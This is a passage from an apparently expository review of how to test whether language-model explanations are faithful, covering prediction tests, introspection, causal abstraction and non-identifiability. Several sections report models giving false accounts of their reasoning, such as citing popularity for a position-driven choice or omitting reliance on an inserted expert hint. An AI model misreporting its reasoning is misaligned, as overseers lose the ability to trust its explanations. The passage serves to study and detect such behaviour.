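Language models may be imperfect substitutes for human readers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied roughly as often as people agreed with each other, but agreement among people was only fair to moderate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human users as well as models. According to Mayne and colleagues, its results were also positive, though they covered only one subject area.

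### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gains for the top three models in each family were:

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
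|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

One example shows how a model's own explanation can help a reader predict it better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low pay and position for her age and education. In the paired description, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read its own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

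Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs. Self-explanations had a consistent but small advantage over other models' explanations. The latter produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that any capable model could supply. This may be why self-explanations did so badly on the unexpected behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues selected, where a sensible guess about the cause is more likely to be wrong.

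The comparison is also unfair to the outsider, because the other models were explaining their own answers rather than the tested model's. An outsider who had seen a thousand of GPT-5.2's predictions might have learned that it gives great weight to how long someone has worked at a company.

The remaining advantage doesn't have to come from introspection either. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. A model might not even need self-knowledge. If it has learned to associate recent hiring with leaving, that association could influence both its predictions and its explanations of them.

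### Direct tests of introspection

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did. This is stronger evidence of privileged access than a comparison with an observer that lacked such training, but it concerns what a model would do, not why. A model could work out its answer internally and report some property of it without access to how it reached that answer.

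Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on a question closer to explanation, namely whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of their own behaviour, and trained each on the same number of examples of the other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Earlier tests with hints had conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, while Belinda Li and colleagues found it in the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear on varied tasks only after more training.

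Models can still learn to predict themselves better. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered "yes" when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered "no". Both improved significantly after training on edits to ordinary prompts. But on most of the tests they did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, so the improvement doesn't require introspection.

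*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it covers, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey also mentions Jack Lindsey's concept injection tests, in which a researcher adds a concept's representation to a model's activations and checks whether the model can report it. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, this method can show that a report depends on an internal state. But even a model that reliably detected an inserted concept might be unable to report which of its many parallel processes had led it to reject a loan.

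### Accurate predictions from a false account

An explanation can misdescribe a model's process and still lead to good predictions. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the model's choice correctly with the original list, but usually not after the show was moved.

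Using realistic inputs can make such errors harder to find. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because changing one feature at a time can produce implausible people, such as an executive with a very low salary. But if executives in the data are always well paid, explanations based on salary can appear faithful even when the model relies on job level. Testing the model on the implausible executive would reveal which feature it used.

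Claude's explanation of how it adds 36+59 shows a different limitation. Anyone who knows that Claude is good at addition can already predict its answers to similar sums, so an explanation can barely improve those predictions. A true account of the parallel routes Claude uses would therefore score no better than its false one about carrying.

A true explanation may also fail to improve predictions. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen arbitrarily. If so, its explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess such a claim without running the model repeatedly. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a complete list of a model's weights, which is perfectly faithful but which no person could use to predict an answer.

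### Whether good predictions are evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that users' performance on a task is unrelated to faithfulness, but the task they discuss differs from simulation. In their invented example, a heat-map helps people answer trivia questions correctly. In simulation, people predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal balanced their examples between correct and incorrect model outputs so that students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

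A version of the heat-map trick could still work in a simulation test. Suppose a model wrote random explanations, but made them longer when a small change to the input wouldn't alter its answer. Predictors could learn to use the length, and their accuracy would rise even though the explanations contained nothing true about the model's reasons.

The disagreement is over whether an explanation that lets a reader predict a model perfectly could still be unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model, but they also describe a score of 1 as perfectly faithful, which doesn't follow. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, so an explanation that allows perfect prediction of both can be true of only one. If faithfulness means accuracy about the process, as it does for Jacovi and Goldberg, that explanation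 is unfaithful to the other model.

A reliable prediction may be enough for an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would get her a loan. But a regulator who needs to know whether the lender used the applicant's postcode has to find out how the model made the decision.

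## Matching the steps inside the network

The regulator, who wants to know how the lender's model made its decision, needs a stricter definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful if it describes an algorithm that is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that, given a mapping between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables, the algorithm responds to interventions as the network does. Every step the explanation describes must have a counterpart in the network with the same causes and effects, though the explanation doesn't have to mention neurons.

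### A circuit that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, also holds in the second. The answer is yes for AA BB, where the objects within each pair match, and for AB CD, where they differ. The answer is no for AA BC, where only the first pair matches.

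A natural algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first two objects match, and B₂ records whether the last two match. The answer, C, is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small hand-built network that performs the task when each object is coded as 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units, which it calculates from the inputs X₁ to X₄:

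H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂), H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄), H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)

If the first two objects match, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of these units is 1 and the other is 0. The remaining layers combine p = H₁ + H₂ with q = H₃ + H₄ to give the output:

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

This is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. No unit in the network carries the label "the first pair matches", so we need an alignment map, a function that says which internal states count as which variables:

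| Variable in the algorithm | Matching units | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| The four objects | X₁ to X₄ | Same value |
| B₁: the first pair matches | H₁ and H₂ | Yes if the two units are equal |
| B₂: the second pair matches | H₃ and H₄ | Yes if the two units are equal |
| C: the answer | Y | Yes if Y is 0 |

The network has four more hidden units, which help to calculate Y. They correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and the map ignores them.

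### Interchange interventions

To check the map, we can change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two still give the same answer. The usual method is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. We run the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its units to the values they take on another input, the source.

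Let the base be 0, 0, 1, 1, for which both pairs match and the answer is yes. Let the source be 1, 0, 0, 0, for which the first pair differs. If we copy B₁ from the source into the algorithm's run on the base, B₁ becomes "no" while B₂ is still "yes", so the answer changes to no. In the network, we copy H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0 from the source. Now p is 1 and q is 0, so Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means no.

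In general, the algorithm M is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i))

Here ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. We get the same values whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

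This requirement can rule out explanations that pass every test of prediction. Suppose someone said that the network compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. For objects coded as 0 or 1, this method always gives the right answer, so a reader who believed the explanation would predict the network's output perfectly. But every hidden unit is 0 for both 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1, even though the first and third objects match only in the first case, so the network can't be using that comparison.

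Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The hand-built circuit scores 100%. For yes-or-no answers, a score near 50% is usually no better than chance.

### Variables spread over several neurons

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20° and stores the result in two neurons, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. It outputs yes if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8.

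For the base inputs 0, 1, the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source inputs 1, 1, they hold 0.60 and 1.28. An algorithm that copies the first input from the source should answer yes, because both inputs are then 1. But copying the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, so the network answers no. If we rotate the activations back by 20° before copying and restore the rotation afterwards, the network answers yes.

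The researchers therefore developed a method that learns the rotation. They applied it to a network that had learned the two-pairs task through training, with random lists of numbers as the objects. When they matched variables directly to groups of neurons, interchange-intervention accuracy for the natural algorithm was at most 73%. With a learned rotation, it reached 100% in the first layer. Another algorithm, which stores only the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step, scored around 50%, so the test could distinguish the two algorithms even though both always give the correct answers.

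The method searches for the rotation that gives the best score, so it might find a match where none exists. It could raise the score above chance in very large networks with random weights, though not in small ones. Researchers have to restrict the maps they allow, because the definition becomes trivial without any restriction.

Even a perfect score can be misread. In the same study, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A variable recording whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But the researchers could split its representation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network might therefore have only stored the two words at that point, without computing whether the first implies the second.

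### Replacing Texas with California

A similar test is possible in a large language model. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the US state. If Claude 3.5 Haiku follows this algorithm, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of another state should change the capital it names, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

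This happened when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features and the model answered "Sacramento". They had found the California features by giving the model the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". They had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

Other interventions targeted the steps separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

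This was looser than a true interchange intervention, which copies values that the network itself produces. The researchers set features to negative multiples of their usual values and chose how strongly to activate the replacements. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the case as a benchmark because the test was independent of the explanation, and a wrong explanation would have failed it. They also note that the features belong to the imitation network that the researchers trained, not to Claude. This limitation remains, but it is less serious because Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento", so a seriously wrong imitation would probably have predicted effects that never appeared.

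The explanation is also incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. If the shortcut had been strong enough to determine the answer, the model would still have output "Austin" after they replaced Texas. The two-step explanation therefore describes the more important route, at least for this prompt and this strength of intervention.

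### The four requirements of Barez and colleagues

Barez and colleagues also define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction, and they divide this into four requirements. Their paper is about chains of thought. In one example, a trace finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm by calculating the third side as 13 cm and adding the three sides to get 30 cm.

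- Causal relevance: each stated step affects the answer. If the model would still answer 30 after someone replaced a step with its negation, that step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the stated reasoning and not from something else. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model might copy 32 from it without mentioning the hint.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal operation.
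- Soundness: the steps follow the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

Relevance, dependence and completeness all concern whether the text describes the computation accurately, and causal abstraction can test them together. If a stated step is irrelevant, changing its counterpart in the network won't have the effect that the algorithm predicts. If the text omits a cause that can determine the answer, some interventions will also produce results that differ from the algorithm's predictions.

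Soundness concerns the quality of the reasoning, so it doesn't belong in the definition of faithfulness. Suppose a model miscalculates the third side as 16, adds 5, 12 and 16, and answers 33. A trace that reports these steps is faithful but unsound. If the model writes 16 but answers 30, the trace is unfaithful, because the model must have used something other than the stated 16. Both traces contain the same mistake, so soundness can't distinguish them. A model that copied the false hint could write "I took 32 from the prompt", which would be faithful but a poor reason for the answer.

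Barez and colleagues partly accept this. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason incorrectly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. They defend the requirement by saying that we sometimes want models whose computation has a sound structure that people can follow. That is a reasonable goal for the model, but requiring soundness of the explanation would penalise an accurate report of a bad decision.

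Relevance and dependence also need adjusting for post-hoc explanations. Negating a written step can change the answer only if the model reads the step before it answers. When the explanation comes after the answer, researchers have to intervene on the internal state that the step describes.

### From a sentence to an internal claim

The claim "I carried the 1" in Claude's account of 36+59 names a variable, the carry, and implies that replacing it with its value from a sum such as 31+52, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 95 to 85. Dalton's attempts to change the carry in Olmo-3 were tests of this kind. The claim doesn't specify which activations represent the carry, so the researcher has to choose them, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such choices as part of what the test evaluates. A failed test may therefore mean that the claim is false or that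 the researcher chose the wrong activations.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, partly automate the process. In one of their examples, a model has to name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. The method has three steps:

1. Extract the concept. Another language model reads the explanation and picks out the intermediate claim, here that the director was Ingmar Bergman.
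2. Look for it in the network. A decoding method turns activations from the processing of the question into text, and the researchers check whether "Ingmar Bergman" appears.
3. Score the explanation. It counts as faithful if the concept appears in at least one of the activations examined.

When the models answered this type of question correctly, 48% of the smallest Gemma 2 model's explanations were faithful by this measure, compared with 69% of the largest model's. In another example, a model answered correctly and named the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, but its activation decoded to Noam Chomsky.

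As with the carry that Dalton detected, finding a concept doesn't prove that the model used it. When a concept isn't found, the decoder may have failed or the model may have taken a shortcut. Even when the models answered correctly, the researchers found the correct intermediate concept only 48% to 65% of the time.

For classifying news articles and legal texts, Bhan and colleagues used a more direct test. They estimated a direction in the activations for each concept, subtracted it in increasing amounts and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. The score is the share of concepts in the explanation that have an effect:

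F = (number of mentioned concepts with an effect) / (number of mentioned concepts)

For correctly classified news articles, the average score was 55% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 96% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. The formula measures relevance but not completeness, so an explanation that names one minor influence and omits the main one gets a perfect score.

### Activation patching for whole explanations

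In 2024, Yeo and colleagues proposed a measure that only compares the activations that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, so nobody has to extract claims from the text.

Once the researchers have replaced a few words of the question, the effect of restoring one original activation is

effect = p(original output, with the activation restored) − p(original output, without it)

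For example, if replacing the words lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the effect of that activation is 0.4. The researchers repeated this for every layer and for every position from the replaced words onwards, and averaged the effects on the explanation over its tokens. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the effects for the answer and those for the explanation. It is 1 if the effects have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated.

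Earlier work had often disrupted the input with random noise. Yeo and colleagues tested a small Gemma 2 model and found that noise left it with almost no preference between two answers, while replacing words switched its preference correctly. The effects they measured by replacing words were therefore less likely to reflect confusion in the model.

Across three tasks, the base Gemma 2 models scored between −0.06 and 0.39, and those trained to follow instructions scored between 0.11 and 0.51. It is hard to say whether 0.51 is high, because the study doesn't report what an explanation known to be false would score. Other measures disagreed with this one. On common-sense questions, the medium and large instruction-trained models scored 0.39 and 0.37, but a measure that compares the importance of input words gave them 0.89 and 0.15.

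One published example shows that a false explanation can score well, because the measure doesn't check the explanation's content. The question was whether a sentence about two girls in "a room with blue curtains" implies that they are in a room with red curtains. A Gemma 2 model correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence gave no information about the curtains' colour. This is false, and the colour was the word that the researchers replaced to change the answer. The explanation still scored 0.74, well above the average for any model in the study.

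Bhan and colleagues criticise such measures for ignoring what the activations mean. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds that finding the same concepts in a model's reasoning and its prediction isn't enough to show faithfulness. It removes the shared concepts from the prediction and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests the measures themselves. It edits models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and counts how often a measure scores the more faithful one higher.

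Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows why such controls matter. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. In three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The models might still have drawn on the expert's opinion internally when writing their explanations, without naming it, so he looked for evidence of this in the activations.

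In the most promising case, he found a direction that identified the suggested option very accurately, and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction. But when he fitted a direction the same way to scrambled labels, so that it no longer encoded which option was suggested, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence therefore had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. A fourth model passed one of his tests, though the real and control interventions differed in size. He concludes that his experiments leave the question open. Even a positive result would not have made the explanations faithful, because they still didn't mention the expert.

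Interventions are more informative when the researcher predicts a particular new answer, as with Sacramento. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) applied this idea to chains of thought by patching the activations behind each stated step and checking for the predicted answer. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. Editing the text of the same steps gave a pass rate of 88.2%, so testing only the text made the reasoning look more faithful than testing the activations did. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 68% of steps passed in problems that required two steps of reasoning, but only 30% passed in those that required six.

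## Whether only one internal account fits a network

A causal abstraction of a network is an algorithm that responds to interventions as the network does. An explanation that describes one can be taken to give the network's true reasoning process only if no incompatible explanation also describes one. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations describe causal abstractions of the same network. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

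At the level of numerical operations, a network has a single true process, and anyone who has its weights can list the operations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a list the "straightforward explanation", which is always available but rarely illuminating. A free-text explanation replaces billions of operations with a few steps, and it is less clear that a network has a single true process at that level.

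### A network that computes exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether only one internal account fits a network, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden layers of three units each.

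There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A network can contain both methods, as in this invented example with inputs a and b:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b), h₄ = max(0, b − a)

Y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers 1 if Y is above 0.5.

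| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gives the right answers by the first method if we delete h₃ and h₄, and by the second if we delete h₁ and h₂ instead. Each pair is a circuit, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and each reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

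A single unit can also have more than one interpretation. With a threshold between 0 and 1, h₁ shows whether at least one input is 1, and with a threshold between 1 and 2, it shows whether both are. Both interpretations fit the table, but an intervention rules out the second. When we copy h₁ = 1 from the input 0, 1 into a run on 0, 0, Y rises to 1 and the answer changes. Under the second interpretation nothing should change, because "both inputs are 1" is false in both runs.

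Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in their XOR network on its own and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted the units of each of these circuits as logic gates, requiring only that the gates fit the circuit's ordinary activity, as both interpretations of h₁ do. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

In the other, stricter search, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its steps under interchange interventions, which copy values from a run on another input. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each, so even this causal test did not single out one algorithm.

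As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

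The researchers trained networks with three units in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations that fit a network fell significantly up to four gates, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity, and then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but they also have vastly more units.

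The counts overstate the problem for free text. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a sentence such as "I checked that exactly one input was 1" doesn't mention units. The 159 mappings involve only two algorithms, so they would support only two descriptions of the method. In the invented network above, both methods operate at once, so a description of either one is incomplete but compatible with a description of the other.

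### Mapping any network to any algorithm

A more general problem concerns the alignment map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, we can map any network to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

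- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all possible texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the trick works because each input produces a distinct activation, so a complicated enough map can identify the inputs from their activations. It can then compute the algorithm's output after an intervention and choose an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The network and the algorithm then agree after every interchange intervention, although the algorithm's steps may exist only in the map. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a rule.

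They also tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models. In each test sentence, two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With flexible, non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not satisfy the theorem's last assumption. A perfect score therefore can't show on its own that a network uses an algorithm.

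The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. In their tests on the two-pairs task, the algorithm that stores only the first object still scored near 50% with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

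### Restricting the maps

The usual way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation applies the same transformation to every activation, so it can't act as a lookup table for individual inputs. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score only after full training, and its score roughly tracked how well it could do the task.

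But this restriction assumes that the network encodes each variable along a straight line or in a flat subspace of its activations. A linear search may miss a variable encoded along a curve. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Sutter and colleagues argue against the assumption, citing the finding that language models represent numbers on a helix. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences clearly non-linearly, but know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Simple maps may therefore miss real variables, while complex ones can find variables that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

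Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causes and effects would exclude such cases. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough unless we also limit the mappings.

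In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all of them explain the network's behaviour. We almost always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of its answers at one moment. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps us make those predictions.

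They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses a general idea of sameness and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with arrows. A map that acts as a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that success. Sutter and colleagues' map for people's names failed to carry over in this way when the names changed.

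This is a good reason to reject contrived maps, but more than one account may still remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on unseen data. Testing new inputs will eliminate some of them. But if two methods give the same answer to every input, no such test can distinguish them, and only an intervention inside the network could. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks, so their proposal isn't a general rule.

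### A carry that the model may not use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also make a network seem to follow a rule that it doesn't. In their leading example, a linear map can make a competent English model appear to use an absurd grammar rule, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is" but "the woman are").

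In a simplified example, an activation contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, n, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. For "The man next to the counter", both numbers are −1. A linear map can record the activation as g and n − g, which is 0 here. Copying g = 1 from a sentence about a woman while keeping n − g at 0 changes n to 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the map records n relative to g.

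A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Researchers proved that invertible linear maps can create such features if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

Their other main case is the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but earlier researchers using rotations could not find a carry variable in it. With a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a carry variable that did well on the usual test. For example, a successful intervention on 27+64 removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81.

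This variable also consisted of two directions. One separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other, at right angles to it, moved the answer up or down by 10. The researchers could also link the first direction to changes of sizes other than 10, which a real carry would not produce. Removing both directions from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

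This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the variable, though models can sometimes compensate for damage. It doesn't show that Llama never carries, because Llama might represent the carry non-linearly. But a researcher who looked only at the intervention score would have accepted the explanation "I carried the 1" based on a connection that the map had created.

Parasite features are a different problem from non-identifiability, since a map could be the only one that passes and still be spurious. But they make non-identifiability worse by adding false candidates. Some further checks can expose them. When the researchers fitted the same kind of map to real grammatical agreement, such as "the key is" and "the keys are", the direction that separated the inputs also pointed towards the correct outputs.

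### Whether uniqueness matters

Some philosophers think we don't need a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets us predict or control the system well enough for our purposes, and several different explanations can do this. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically and give a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are written in terms of different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

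The pragmatic view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model. But it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a lender's model used an applicant's postcode, because an explanation can be useful for controlling the model and still be wrong about that.

A second reply is that many accounts describe the same process at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries the algorithm out. When Claude computes 36+59, the statements "Claude added the numbers", "it estimated about 92 and found that the last digit was 5" and "it multiplied matrices" can all be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision.

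Accounts at different levels don't conflict, so they don't threaten faithfulness. This argument doesn't apply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the behaviour and the kind of simplification fixed, which puts their competing algorithms at the same level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle for a theory to make many accurate and novel predictions while being far from the truth. Similarly, a network's success on new data suggests that its representations correspond to real things. And an explanation that accurately predicts the network's activations layer by layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

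This argument sets a high standard, because matching the activations at every layer is much harder than matching the output. It gives us a reason to trust an explanation that meets the standard, but no reason to believe that only one explanation can meet it. If two rival explanations predict the activations equally well, the argument supports both.

### Testing whether two networks use the same method

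We can also ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either one works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a network may have several interpretations, so they compare families of networks. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

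In one test of whether two networks share an interpretation, researchers create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then compare the variants' activations by measuring how well a linear transformation converts one set into another. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, they conclude that the two networks probably share an interpretation. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

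They tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of naming the person who receives something, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families resembled one another, but congruity between the two families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

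A low score might reflect differences in how two networks store information rather than in the algorithms they use, and Sun and Toneva's method relies on knowing which parts of a network don't matter. The results still count against the idea that any algorithm describes a network as well as any other. If one model sorts and another counts, "I sorted the list" is a better explanation for the first than for the second, even if neither has a unique interpretation. The method doesn't identify the interpretation two networks share, so to confirm that explanation, researchers would need to compare the model with a network they already knew to sort.

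### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their small networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the rest of the network contains at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

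Research suggests that non-uniqueness persists in language models, although they are too large for anyone to list every possible explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters contain circuits that differ in structure but do the same job. This kind of non-uniqueness is fairly harmless for free-text explanations, because one sentence could describe all of the circuits.

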